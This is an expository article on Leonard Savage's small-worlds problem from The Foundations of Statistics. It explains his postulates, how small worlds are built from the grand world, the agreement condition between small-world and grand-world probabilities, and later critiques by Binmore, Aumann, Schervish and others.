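# Savage's small-worlds problem as stated in The Foundations of Statistics (1954)

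## Why Savage's theory has to be applied to small problems

The small-worlds problem belongs to decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when the results of the choice are uncertain. The American statistician Leonard J. Savage posed it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), which lays down axioms for rational choice and derives from them a person's probabilities and a scale of how much the person values each outcome. Read literally, the theory concerns one decision that settles a whole life, which nobody can make. People decide whether to buy a car or where to hold a picnic, and they ignore almost everything else. Savage called a simplified situation like this a small world. The problem is to say when a choice that looks right inside a small world is also right when the person takes everything into account. Savage raised the question in section 2.5 and tried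 to answer it in section 5.5.

### States, consequences and acts

In Savage's model, the world is whatever the person is uncertain about. A state is a description of every relevant aspect of the world. Exactly one state is true, and the person does not know which. An event is a set of states. If the world is a box of a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten, it has 2¹² = 4,096 states, and the event that exactly one egg is rotten contains 12 of them.

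A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. Savage's examples include money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

In Savage's example, a man comes into the kitchen just after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet, and he offers to finish making it. A sixth egg lies unbroken beside the bowl and must be either used in the omelet or wasted. He has three acts to choose from, and the egg has two possible states.

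| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | omelet of six eggs | no omelet; the five good eggs wasted |
| Break into saucer | omelet of six eggs; one saucer to wash | omelet of five eggs; one saucer to wash |
| Throw away | omelet of five eggs; a good egg wasted | omelet of five eggs |

Each of the six cells holds a different consequence. The act "break into bowl" is the function that gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten.

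The man might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, in which case he could not fill in the table. Savage's answer was to add states. Two conditions of the egg and two answers to the question about the omelet make four states, and each act again has a definite consequence in each state. He thought it obvious that "this solution works in the greatest generality", though he allowed that a thorough analysis might not be trivial.

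The theory starts from the person's preferences among acts. Write f ≤ g when the person does not prefer f to g. Savage imposed seven postulates on this relation:

- P1: the person can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: only the states in which two acts differ bear on the choice between them.
- P3: learning that an event holds does not alter preferences among consequences, unless the person regards the event as virtually impossible.
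- P4: which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: the person prefers some consequence to some other.
- P6: the person can divide the world into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing an act on any one of them, to any consequence whatever, leaves a strict preference standing.
- P7: if the person does not prefer f to any single consequence of g, then the person does not prefer f to g, and the same holds with the order reversed.

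P2 is the postulate that most often draws objections. Pawitan and Lee (2021) explain it in *On rereading Savage* with a race between three horses. One ticket pays $100 if horse A wins, and another pays $100 if horse B wins. If both tickets are changed to also pay $100 if horse C wins, then under P2 someone who preferred the A ticket must still prefer it, because both tickets pay the same if C wins.

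From the seven postulates Savage proved that the person behaves as if guided by two sets of numbers. One is a probability P, defined for every event. The other is a utility U, defined for every consequence and unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The person ranks acts by expected utility:

f ≤ g exactly when E[U(f)] ≤ E[U(g)].

For an act f with finitely many consequences, the expected utility E[U(f)] is the sum of each consequence's utility times the probability of getting it. The probabilities are personal, so two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different ones. Neither needs to have numbers in mind, because the numbers are inferred from their choices.

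Some invented utilities show how this works in the kitchen. Let a six-egg omelet be worth 10, or 9 with a saucer to wash; a five-egg omelet 8, or 7 with the saucer, or 7.5 with a good egg wasted; and the ruined breakfast 0. If p is the man's probability that the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl has expected utility 10p, the saucer 7 + 2p, and throwing the egg away 8 − 0.5p. He should throw the egg away if p is below 0.4, use the saucer if p lies between 0.4 and 0.875, and trust the egg only above that. (Strictly, P6 requires infinitely many states, so two will not do. Savage's illustration of how to get very fine events is a long run of coin tosses, which the man could add to his description of the world.)

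Savage compared the postulates to logic, and his main use for them was "to police my own decisions for consistency" rather than to describe people's psychology. Someone who found that their preferences violated a postulate would want to revise a preference, much as people revise a belief when they find that it contradicts another.

### From the omelet to a whole life

The omelet table seems to stop too early, because if the bad egg goes into the bowl, the man must still decide what else to have for breakfast and how to make peace with his wife. Savage replied that the table lists too few acts. It should replace "break into bowl" with entries such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", and another that ends with the family at a neighboring restaurant. Each entry is then a policy, a plan that fixes in advance what to do in every contingency, so the man makes one choice among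 policies instead of a series of decisions. Savage pointed out that statisticians already worked this way when they insisted on choosing an experiment's design and method of analysis together, before any data came in.

The same reasoning applies beyond breakfast. The restaurant costs money that the family might want next month, and next month's choices affect those of next year. Folding each later decision into the earlier one eventually leaves a single decision. In section 5.5 Savage described it as the decision how to live, which a person might in principle make once and for all. He called this an extreme idealization and said that it had guided the book's whole argument until then. A footnote adds that the idea applies to someone mature enough to choose a policy for the rest of life, not to a newborn baby. The states relevant to such a choice make up what he called the grand world, the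 full set of states the person could take into account, with everything relevant described.

In Savage's formal statement, any function from states to consequences counts as an act, whether or not anyone could perform it, and P1 requires the person to rank all of them. The number of acts grows quickly with the number of states. With two states and six consequences there are 6² = 36 acts, three of which are available to the man in the kitchen. If the world is instead the box of a dozen eggs, which has 4,096 states, the same six consequences give 6 to the power 4,096 acts, a number with more than three thousand digits.

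Savage used two proverbs to describe two attitudes to future choices. "Look before you leap" means surveying the possible states and the available policies, and settling on a policy now. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means leaving later choices until they arise. He found some truth in both. He thought a person should look ahead if doing so doesn't take too much time or money, but that there are countless choices nobody has the time or money to think through unless they arise.

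Following the proverb "Look before you leap" to its logical extreme would mean choosing a policy for one's whole life, down to the smallest details. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being can do anything remotely like it, not because the person might regret the policy if things turned out differently. He wrote that planning a picnic or playing a game of chess this way is beyond us, even after the states and acts have been artificially cut to the narrowest reasonable limits.

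A person has to decide when to stop deliberating, for example at bowl, saucer and bin, without help from the theory, because the theory assumes that deliberation takes no time or effort. Savage proposed to pretend this when discussing bets on eggs in section 3.2, "though that is far from the truth" in complicated situations. He had thought of treating deliberation as another act to choose, but suspected that any formal attempt would lead to an endless regress, presumably because one would then have to deliberate about whether to deliberate.

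Savage called the "look before you leap" principle "preposterous if carried to extremes", but he thought it worth studying because the second proverb, about crossing a bridge when one comes to it, depends on it. To follow the second proverb is to confine attention artificially to a world so small that one can look before leaping there. The man with the egg, for example, ignores next month's budget and fully considers two states and three acts. If people make real decisions this way, a theory of looking before leaping is the theory they need, provided they have picked suitable small worlds.

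Savage wrote that he was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds" and believed that the selection might be a matter of judgment and experience, for which no complete and sharp principles exist. He took some comfort from the fact that everyone has practice at making the selection and that people largely agree in the results. This agreement is weak reassurance, since people could agree on a way of simplifying a problem and all be misled by it. The selection matters because, as he conceded in section 5.5, any claim of his theory to realism rests on the idea that some ordinary decisions reproduce, in miniature, the mechanism of the single grand decision.

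More recently, Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, sketches a limited reasoner who first constructs a small world and then analyzes it with probabilities. He too finds the first stage harder to formalize. He also gives a reason to think the grand decision is out of reach. Cooper (1990) proved that exact probabilistic updating is NP-hard, so no known general method for it stays fast as the problem grows.

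### Did Savage restrict his theory to small worlds?

Many later writers cite section 2.5 as a warning about where the theory is valid. The economist Ken Binmore has argued for this reading most strongly. In the abstract of *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016), he wrote that Savage denied that his theory, which economists call Bayesian decision theory, applies in large worlds. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), he applied the words "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to any use of the theory outside a small world. He compared economists who use it everywhere to people who apply Euclid's geometry to the whole surface of the earth. The angles of a small triangle on the ground add up to 180 degrees as nearly as anyone can measure, but those of a very large one add up to more.

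Savage's son, Sam L. Savage, agrees in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), where he takes his father to mean that the axioms apply only when a person can list every situation they might face and the probability of each.

The text gives this reading real support. Savage thought that people can use the theory only in small worlds, and he said that the alternative is beyond human power. But his strong words have a narrower target than Binmore gives them. Savage called the "Look before you leap" principle preposterous when carried to extremes, and he called the demand to choose a policy for one's entire life here and now utterly ridiculous. He did not say that the postulates fail for large worlds, and in section 2.3 he said nearly the opposite, that "in principle no harm is done by taking the larger of two worlds". He even considered adopting once and for all a world that covers the entire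 history of the universe. His objections were that this description is vague and that smaller worlds are simpler to work with.

Section 5.5 fits Binmore's reading even less well. In it, Savage assumed that the person's preferences over the grand world already satisfy the postulates, and asked whether a small world inherits them and yields the same probabilities. The comparison with Euclid therefore reverses Savage's concern. Euclid's axioms work well for small triangles and fail for large ones, whereas Savage assumed his postulates held in the grand world and worried about the small one. He limited what people can do with the theory without limiting where its standard of consistency holds.

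The younger Savage's gloss also needs correcting, because a person does not have to know the chances before applying the axioms. The axioms yield those chances from the person's preferences.

Binmore also proposes an account of what Savage found ridiculous. In this account, a person starts with gut feelings, asks what probabilities those feelings would suggest after each possible course of future events, and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. Binmore calls this massaging and says it is feasible only in a small world. The idea has some basis in Savage's practice. Binmore recalls that when the French economist Maurice Allais caught Savage giving inconsistent answers to a pair of choices, Savage revised them, and in section 2.6 of the book Savage describes revising circular preferences in the same way. But the passage on the two proverbs is about choosing policies and does not mention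 adjusting probabilities. Savage does not introduce personal probability until the next chapter. Binmore presents the account as his own reading, and it should be treated as one.

A separate disagreement concerns what makes a world large. Binmore's leading example is science, where we cannot guess which possibilities future investigators will think worth listing. The philosopher Simon Huttegger (2017), in *Large Worlds*, makes a similar distinction. He says that one fully knows the structure of the situation in a small world, while some relevant aspect may be unknown or unforeseen in a large one. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?*, characterize large worlds by uncertainty and ignorance. Their example of a small world is a manufacturer who uses solid geometry to find the can that holds 12 ounces of soup with the least tin.

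Savage himself distinguished smaller worlds from larger ones by how coarsely they are described. The brown egg in a box of a dozen makes a smaller world than the whole box. "The brown egg is rotten" completely describes a state of the smaller world, but it covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the larger one. The larger world is reduced to the smaller by neglecting distinctions between states, which Savage noted is different from leaving some states out. The distinction between small and large worlds does not depend on ignorance, since a person may know about the other eleven eggs and choose not to consider them. It does not depend on uncertainty either, since the man with the omelet is uncertain about his egg even though his world is tiny. The soup can example involves no uncertainty, so Savage's theory is not needed there.

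Chess shows the difference between the two ideas. The rules are known and every piece is in view, so chess should be a small world by Huttegger's definition, but Savage named it as something beyond our power to plan. Binmore says in a footnote that a game is a small world in Savage's sense almost by definition, which is difficult to reconcile with what Savage wrote. Savage's text fits much better with an earlier definition of Binmore's. *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (Binmore, 2007) called a world small if it is always feasible to look before one leaps. By that test chess is a large world for any human player because it has so many possibilities.

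The reading in terms of unknown structure has some support in Savage. He doubted that anyone could make the all-inclusive description of the universe precise without spoiling its universality, so nobody can write down his largest world. Huttegger (2017), in *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds*, comes closest to combining this reading with Savage's own. He keeps Savage's point that a large world allows a finer description, and adds that the extra distinctions may not be readily accessible to the person.

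In Savage's omelet example, a man who wonders whether one rotten egg will spoil the omelet can account for his ignorance by splitting each of his states in two, one for each answer. He can do this only if he has thought of the question, and Savage gave no procedure for someone who hasn't.

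## Building a small world from the grand world

In section 5.5 Savage started from the grand world and built the small one from it. He knew this was unrealistic. He said he would talk about the grand situation "tongue in cheek" because he had no better method, and he hoped readers would agree that he did not rely on it too heavily. He wanted to say exactly what a small world leaves out, so he needed a fuller world to compare it with.

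Constructing a small world requires choosing how to group the states of the grand world and what to treat as a consequence. The acts of the small world and the person's preferences among them then follow by definition.

### Grouping the states

The box of a dozen eggs can stand in for the grand world. A person who cares only about the brown egg sorts the grand world's states into two groups of 2,048, according to whether that egg is good or rotten. Each group is a single state of the small world. The groups form a partition, meaning every grand-world state falls into exactly one of them. The state in which only the brown egg is rotten and the state in which all twelve are rotten both remain in the model, but the person no longer tells them apart.

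The same box yields other small worlds. A cook who needs ten good eggs would group the states by the number of rotten eggs. This gives 13 small-world states of very unequal size. One grand-world state has no rotten eggs, 12 have one, 66 have two, and 924 have six. Neither small world is a finer version of the other, because the cook's has no event "the brown egg is rotten" and the first has no event "exactly one egg is rotten".

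Savage warned that a small-world state has to be read in two ways, as an element of the small world and as a set of grand-world states. The same goes for events. A small-world event B̄ (the bar marks small-world symbols) is a collection of these sets, and their union is a grand-world event, which Savage wrote [B̄]. In the cook's world, "at most one egg is rotten" is a collection of two small-world states, and its [B̄] contains 13 states of the box.

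Savage thought deleting states could be useful when the person regards them as virtually impossible. But if a deleted state has nonzero probability, that probability is lost from the model. Grouping states preserves it, because the probability of a group is the total probability of its members.

This also helps to explain Savage's claim that taking the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. A bet that pays $5 if the brown egg is rotten is also an act on the whole box, where it pays $5 in 2,048 states and nothing in the rest. The chance of winning is the same in both descriptions. But the larger world is less simple, and the very largest is also vague. Savage's list of possible worlds includes the temperature in Chicago at noon yesterday and the temperature there at every noon from the year 1 to the year 4000. The longer record doesn't help someone who wants to know whether yesterday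 was freezing.

Modica's *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (1991) describes a different way to build a small world. The decision maker starts with nothing, adds every relevant aspect that comes to mind, and then stops, suspecting that the description is still incomplete. Because they are unaware of the missing distinctions, they have no finer states to group, and each small-world state is a single point to them. This construction seems to fit someone who has run out of things to consider, whereas Savage's suits the egg buyer, who could describe the whole box but doesn't need to.

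### Choosing the consequences

Savage introduced the second choice with the example of a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep his money and go without a car. In the simplest analysis, Jones is choosing among three sure enjoyments, with no uncertainty involved. Savage allowed that this analysis may be good enough in some contexts.

But what a car is worth to Jones depends on things he doesn't know. The convertible is more fragile than the sedan, and it makes up for this only if he can arrange a long vacation in a warm and scenic part of the country. The value of keeping the thousand dollars is uncertain too. If he expected an illness in the family to leave him short of money, he would not buy a car at all. If he feared severe inflation, he would gladly exchange his cash for a car or almost anything else that lasts.

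One remedy is to describe the outcomes more fully, for example as "the convertible, with a long vacation, a healthy family and stable prices". Even this description leaves open whether it rains on the vacation. Savage doubted that such a process would ever finish, and wrote that a true consequence is an idealization that "can perhaps never be well approximated". In a letter to the mathematician Robert Aumann, quoted by Modica, he conceded that the consequences he had described to Aumann were not ultimate, and added, "An ultimate analysis might seem desirable, but probably it does not exist".

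Aumann had challenged the assumption that a consequence is worth the same to a person in every state. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage remarked in their correspondence that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of difficulties with that assumption. For example, Jones's convertible is worth more to him in states where he gets his vacation.

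Savage's solution was to define a small-world consequence as a grand-world act, so that an act with uncertain results is treated as a sure consequence. For example, "the convertible" is a consequence in the small world but an act in the grand world, where it is a function with a high value in the states where Jones goes on vacation and a lower one where he stays at home. To build a small world, one picks a set of these acts, which Savage called F̄. He took the set to be finite, which made the mathematics simpler and, he thought, sacrificed little insight. By this stage of the book he had also replaced grand-world consequences with their utilities, so a grand-world act is a function that gives a number for each state.

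Modica proposes another way to handle outcomes that are not really sure. Savage's theory makes no difference between receiving a consequence and choosing an act that gives that consequence in every state. Modica separates the two, because a person who distrusts their own description will suspect that the "constant" act could turn out otherwise. Suppose x₀ is a consequence that the person likes exactly as much as the act that seems to guarantee it. For any other consequence x, Modica derives

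value of the act that seems to guarantee x = v(x₀) + α × [v(x) − v(x₀)],

where v is the value of a consequence and α lies between 0 and 1. The act is worth less than x if x is better than x₀, and more than x if x is worse. The number α measures how far the person trusts the model. If x₀ is worth 4, the convertible 10 and α is 0.8, an act that seems certain to deliver the convertible is worth 8.8. This has the advantage of needing no grand world, but the single number α hides the reasons for the doubt. In Savage's version the vacation, the illness and the inflation all remain in the model, as differences between grand-world states.

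### Turning small-world acts into grand-world acts

So far Jones's small world contains no uncertainty of its own. To add some, Savage offered him a choice of lottery tickets, each of which will win the sedan, the convertible, a thousand dollars or nothing. None of these four outcomes is a sure consequence in the strict sense, because Jones may or may not fall ill whatever he wins.

A state of this small world specifies which prize goes with each ticket. With three tickets and four possible prizes there are up to 4³ = 64 states. A small-world act is any function that assigns one of the four prizes to each state, so there are 4⁶⁴ acts, a number with 39 digits. Jones can choose only three of these acts, one for each ticket he could accept.

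Every small-world act corresponds to exactly one grand-world act. In one example, a single ticket wins either the convertible or nothing, and the only other uncertainty is the vacation. The values in this table are invented.

| Grand-world state | Small-world state | Prize | Value to Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ticket wins, vacation | ticket wins | convertible | 10 |
| ticket wins, no vacation | ticket wins | convertible | 4 |
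| ticket loses, vacation | ticket loses | nothing | 2 |
| ticket loses, no vacation | ticket loses | nothing | 0 |

To translate the ticket into a grand-world act, we work row by row. If the second row is the true grand-world state, the small-world state that contains it is "ticket wins", and the ticket's prize there is the convertible. The convertible is worth 4 in that grand-world state. Repeating this for every row gives the last column, which is the grand-world act.

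In symbols, let s be a grand-world state and s̄(s) the small-world state that contains it. Let f̄ be a small-world act, and write f̄(s; s̄) for the value at s of the prize that f̄ assigns to s̄. The corresponding grand-world act f̂ is

f̂(s) = f̄(s; s̄(s)).

The true state enters twice because its group determines the prize, while its finer details determine what the prize is worth.

Savage admitted that the distinction between f̄ and f̂ might be pedantic, but he used it to define preferences in the small world. Jones ranks two small-world acts exactly as he ranks their translations:

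f̄ ≤ ḡ exactly when E(f̂) ≤ E(ĝ).

The expectation is calculated with P, Jones's grand-world probability. His small-world preferences therefore come from his grand-world preferences, so he cannot prefer one ticket in the small world and a different one in the grand world. But the inherited preferences may still violate some of Savage's postulates.

The expected value of a ticket can be worked out prize by prize. For each prize, take its average value over the grand-world states in which the ticket wins it, and multiply by the probability of winning it. Then add up the results. This is Savage's equation (3):

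E(f̂) = Σ E(k̄ | f̄ gives k̄) × P(f̄ gives k̄),

where the sum runs over every prize k̄ in F̄, and "f̄ gives k̄" is the event that the true state lies in a group to which f̄ assigns k̄.

Savage illustrated this with a more unusual lottery, in which the participant may win a car or a goat, be put before a firing squad, or go home as before. Suppose the chances are 0.2 for the car, 0.3 for the goat, 0.01 for the firing squad and 0.49 for no change, and that these outcomes are worth 50, 5, −1,000 and 0 on average. The ticket is then worth 10 + 1.5 − 10 + 0 = 1.5, slightly more than staying out. The car's value of 50 is itself an average. For example, the car could be worth 80 with a vacation and 40 without one, with a one in four chance that its winner gets a vacation.

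The averages in the formula are conditional on winning the prize, which can affect how much the prize is worth. If an employer runs the lottery and arranges for the convertible to go to someone it is about to post to the Arctic, the convertible is worth less, on average, than the same one bought from a dealer.

The construction suits lotteries, where any prize can go with any ticket, better than it suits other small worlds. Any function from states to consequences counts as an act, including one that gives the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2018) point out in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* that the omelet problem therefore requires an act that makes a good six-egg omelet out of five good eggs and a rotten one. The man must rank this impossible act against his real options. The translation to the grand world also requires the act, because "six-egg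 omelet" must have a value even at states where the sixth egg is rotten.

Gaifman and Liu proved that the theory needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, if it is restricted to acts with finitely many consequences. Every small-world act meets this restriction because Savage made F̄ finite. Their result removes the need for a constant act for every consequence, though Savage's translation still requires each small-world consequence to have a value at every grand-world state.

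Savage noted that a prize is, strictly, an opportunity to choose among several acts. A thousand dollars, for example, lets Jones choose among many purchases he could not otherwise afford. Savage thought this description more nearly correct but more complicated, and he avoided it by letting the best act in each set represent the whole set. The best act may depend on later news, but an act can be a policy. If Jones would buy a car unless someone fell ill, and otherwise keep the money, that policy counts as one act and can represent the prize.

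### Using events instead of states

In a technical note, Savage observed that a small world need not have states. One can instead select certain grand-world events and call them the small-world events. If the selection includes an event, it must also include the event that the first does not happen, and if it includes two events, it must include the event that at least one of them happens. Such a selection is a Boolean subalgebra of the algebra of grand-world events. Savage considered this approach more general and more elegant, but kept to states in the main text.

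Coin tossing illustrates the extra generality. Suppose a coin is tossed forever, and take as small-world events only those that a finite number of tosses can settle, such as "the first toss is heads" or "at least two of the first five are tails". These events form a Boolean algebra. Any of them that can happen splits further according to the result of one more toss, so there is no smallest event to serve as a state. The person can consider events as fine as they like without imagining a complete infinite sequence of tosses.

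The coin events in this note do not satisfy an assumption of Savage's main theorem. To derive numerical probabilities from preferences, he had assumed that the events form a σ-algebra, a family that also contains the union of any infinite sequence of its members. "Heads comes up eventually" is the union of "heads on the first toss", "heads on the second toss" and so on, but it is not a coin event because no finite number of tosses is sure to settle it.

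Gaifman and Liu explain where Savage needed the assumption. His proof splits an event into two roughly equal parts and a small remainder, then repeatedly divides the remainder. The remainder becomes as small as one likes but may never vanish, so he used an infinite union to finish the division. He found it odd to require infinite unions in a theory whose probabilities need only add up over finitely many events, but he saw no way to avoid them. Gaifman and Liu avoided them by using branching trees of three-way splits to control many small remainders at once. They proved that a plain Boolean algebra is enough to give a unique probability, provided the events satisfy the fine-division condition that follows from P6.

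Their theorem covers small worlds of the kind in Savage's note, but some exact probabilities are unavailable in them. If the coin is fair, every event determined by n tosses has a probability equal to a whole number divided by 2ⁿ, so none has a probability of exactly one third, though with enough tosses some come arbitrarily close.

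## Why Savage found his own test unsatisfactory, and how others replied

A small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still mislead the person who uses it. Savage called any small world that satisfies them a pseudo-microcosm. The person's preferences inside it imply a probability, Q, which may differ from P, the person's grand-world probability. If the two agree, the pseudo-microcosm is a real microcosm. (The utilities agree automatically.) Savage showed that Q equals P exactly when

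E(j̄ − k̄ | [B̄]) = E(j̄ − k̄)

for any two small-world consequences j̄ and k̄ and every small-world event B̄ of positive probability. Under this agreement condition, his equation (14), one prize is better than another by the same average amount whichever small-world event occurs.

Savage called the agreement condition unsatisfactory because it seemed "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". But he thought a person could check the postulates without knowing the grand world in detail. To check P4, for example, one asks which small-world bets the person prefers. The agreement condition involves P and the grand-world values of the prizes, neither of which can be determined from small-world preferences.

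### What small-world preferences leave open

A good example comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed in a 1987 collection. A man's wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He can choose between a ticket that pays $100 if she survives and one that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. He may well prefer the ticket on her survival, because money would mean little to him if she died.

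The table gives invented values for the husband and for a neighbor who is more hopeful about the operation but has no stake in it. The values include only what the $100 adds to each man's life.

| | Husband | Neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she survives | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Value of $100 if she survives | 10 | 6 |
| Value of $100 if she dies | 2 | 6 |
| Ticket that pays if she survives | 5 | 5 |
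| Ticket that pays if she dies | 1 | 1 |
| Ticket that pays if the coin lands heads | 3 | 3 |

The two men value every ticket equally, so no question about these tickets can tell them apart. Both bet as if her chance of survival were 5/6, which is therefore Q for each of them. The small world is a real microcosm for the neighbor but not for the husband. (More coin tosses would supply the very fine events that P6 requires.)

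The husband still chooses well among the tickets, because he ranks them by their grand-world values. He makes a mistake if he takes 5/6 to be his wife's chance of survival and uses it elsewhere, for instance in deciding whether to look for another surgeon. Another mistake would be to start from the even chance and give the $100 its average value of 6. He would then value the survival and coin tickets at 3 each and think it makes no difference which he takes.

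### Prizes of constant value

To meet the agreement condition, Savage looked to prizes whose value is the same in every grand-world state. If one prize is always worth 8 and another is always worth 3, the difference is always 5, so the pair meets the condition automatically. One such pair is enough, because in a pseudo-microcosm any two prizes of unequal average value give the same Q. If Q equals P for one such pair, it equals P for all of them.

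The husband would need two prizes, one better than the other, each worth as much to him if his wife died as if she lived. Bets with those prizes would reveal the even chance. But a prize that is worth the same in every grand-world state is a grand-world consequence, and the husband can recognize one only by considering everything that might affect its value. Savage conceded that the very idea of such a prize "takes the grand world pretty seriously". He said a conversation with Francesco Brambilla, an Italian statistician, had forced the point into his "reluctant mind".

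The same difficulty arose in his reply to Aumann. Savage accepted that the problem was serious and proposed to describe the consequences more fully. The husband could then imagine that his wife dies medically and yet returns to him in good health, so "$100 and a healthy wife" would have the same value whether or not she survived the operation. This saves the formal theory, but the husband must rank acts that nobody could perform, like the man who has to imagine a good six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg. In the same reply, quoted by Modica, Savage admitted that an ultimate analysis "certainly threatens to be cumbersome".

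### How likely is a person to be misled?

Savage thought it very unlikely that a pseudo-microcosm with the wrong probabilities would deceive anyone, but he called the difficulty of finding a usable criterion "ground for caution". He gave no argument for his optimism, though his postulates do rule out many bad small worlds.

P3 rules out small worlds in which an event reverses a preference between consequences. In an earlier chapter, Savage described someone deciding whether to buy a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. This person prefers the bathing suit but would prefer the racket on learning that the picnic will not be near water. The two purchases therefore cannot serve as consequences in a small world that includes the picnic's location.

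Checking P4 reveals cases in which an event changes the value of different prizes by different proportions. Suppose the husband could also win a month's help with the housework, which is worth 4 to him if his wife survives and 8 if she dies. For this prize, a ticket on her survival is worth 2 and a ticket on the coin is worth 3, so he would bet on the coin. For $100, he would bet on her survival. His choice of event depends on the prize, which violates P4.

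A mismatch between P and Q escapes the postulates only if an event multiplies every difference in value between prizes by the same factor. To see why, suppose an act's prize on an event B̄ changes from k̄ to j̄. Calculated with P, the act's expected value rises by E(j̄ − k̄ | [B̄]) × P([B̄]). Calculated with Q and the average value of each prize, it rises by E(j̄ − k̄) × Q(B̄). In a pseudo-microcosm the two amounts are equal, which is Savage's equation (9), and dividing gives

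E(j̄ − k̄ | [B̄]) / E(j̄ − k̄) = Q(B̄) / P([B̄]).

The prizes do not appear on the right-hand side, so the left-hand side must be the same for every pair of prizes whose average values differ. If the prizes are as varied as money, housework and cars, this would be quite a coincidence, which supports Savage's optimism.

If the prizes are all sums of money, it is not a coincidence. A householder may find any modest sum twice as useful after a kitchen fire as before. If she thinks a fire has a probability of 1%, she will bet as if it were nearly 2%, and checking the postulates will not reveal the discrepancy. Money is an obvious prize to use when asking people for their probabilities, so the danger is greater than Savage's remark suggests. In his own mathematical example of a mismatch, the prizes are all multiples of a single function, much like sums of money. He wrote there that agreement would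 "not at all typically" occur.

### Savage's reassuring case

Savage thought one could confidently assume the agreement condition in some cases, though he could not formally explain that confidence. His example was a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. The number drawn affects an ordinary person's life only through the rules of the lottery, so it should not change what a car or a thousand dollars is worth.

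More precisely, the events that describe the draw are statistically independent of the grand-world acts that serve as prizes. Suppose, as before, that the convertible is worth 10 to Jones with a vacation and 4 without one, and that he has a one in four chance of a vacation. Its average value is 5.5. If number 17 comes up, the chance of a vacation is still one in four, so the average is still 5.5. In general, independence gives

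E(j̄ | [B̄]) = E(j̄) and E(k̄ | [B̄]) = E(k̄),

and subtracting the second equation from the first gives the agreement condition.

Savage made an exception for cases in which the person, or someone connected with them, holds a ticket. If Jones's brother wins a car with number 18 and is willing to lend it, a convertible is worth less to Jones when that number comes up, so the condition fails. But the condition is weaker than independence. If the brother wins money instead, and this pleases Jones equally whatever Jones wins, every prize rises in value by the same amount. The differences between prizes then stay the same, and the condition holds.

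Independence did not give Savage the criterion he wanted, because its usual definition relies on the probability measure P. Two events are independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Savage could express "more probable than" through preferences, by asking which of two events a person would rather bet on. He had no equally simple way to express independence, and wrote that it would be desirable to find "a simple qualitative personal description" of it.

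Jones's bets on his vacation reveal his probabilities only if the number drawn does not affect the value of what he stands to win, and whether it does is in doubt. Asking whether learning the number would change the odds he would accept therefore does not settle the matter. The lottery is also an unusually favorable case, since people often face decisions about illness, jobs and fires, which matter to them partly because they change what everything else is worth.

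### Which outcomes are constant?

Savage's repair assumes that some prizes really do have a constant value, even if a person has trouble finding them. In *Small Worlds and State Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1992) raise the deeper difficulty that theories like Savage's yield a unique probability only relative to a choice of which outcomes count as constant. Often several choices are reasonable, and each can lead to a different "unique" probability.

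Suppose, for example, that a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen next month, and that a trader is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If dollars have constant value, she gives each exchange rate a probability of 1/2. But 100 yen will buy a dollar at the first rate and only two thirds of a dollar at the second, so she would rather win 100 yen at the first rate than at the second. If yen have constant value, the same preferences therefore imply probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

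The algebra behind this is short. If u(x, s) is the value of outcome x in state s, and c(s) is any positive number for each state, then

P(s) × u(x, s) = [P(s) × c(s)] × [u(x, s) / c(s)].

If we multiply the probability of each state s by c(s) and divide the values in that state by c(s), every product of probability and value stays the same, and so does every preference. Rescaling the new probabilities to add up to 1 gives a second description of the same person. The husband's Q arises in this way, with c(s) equal to the value of $100 in state s.

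This also affects the grand world. Savage treated P as the standard that Q should meet, but he derived P by assuming that grand-world consequences have the same value in every state. If someone else may reasonably treat different outcomes as constant in value, the same preferences give a different P. Describing the world in more detail does not by itself remove this freedom.

Schervish and colleagues turned to state-dependent utilities, in which an outcome's value may vary with the state, hoping to find conditions under which preferences determine a unique probability. Both descriptions of the trader rank her bets identically, so the result leaves her choices unchanged but casts doubt on the claim that those choices alone reveal what she believes. This matters because Savage wanted personal probability to serve as a foundation for statistics.

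### Correlations outside the model

In *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992), Robert Bordley and Gordon Hazen argue that Savage's axioms justify maximizing expected utility in small worlds only if the lotteries in different small worlds are independent. If a person leaves out correlations between small worlds, the axioms lead to a nonlinear model, in which the value of a gamble is no longer a simple average of the values of its prizes.

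Suppose an employee can choose between two bonus schemes tied to her firm's results, which are equally likely to be good or bad. One pays $150 in a good year and $50 in a bad one. The other pays $110 in a good year and $90 in a bad one. In a good year she has plenty of overtime, so an extra dollar is worth only 0.9 to her, while in a bad year it is worth 1.1. The first scheme is worth (150 × 0.9 + 50 × 1.1)/2 = 95, and the second is worth 99. If a coin toss decided the payments instead, both schemes would be worth 100.

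An observer who knew only the payments and their chances would conclude that she dislikes variation in her income. Yet in any given year the hundredth dollar is worth as much to her as the first. Her apparent caution comes from the overtime, which belongs to another small world. An observer who inferred her probabilities from her choices would instead conclude that she gives a good year a probability of only 0.45 and doesn't mind variation at all. At that probability, the expected payments are $95 and $99.

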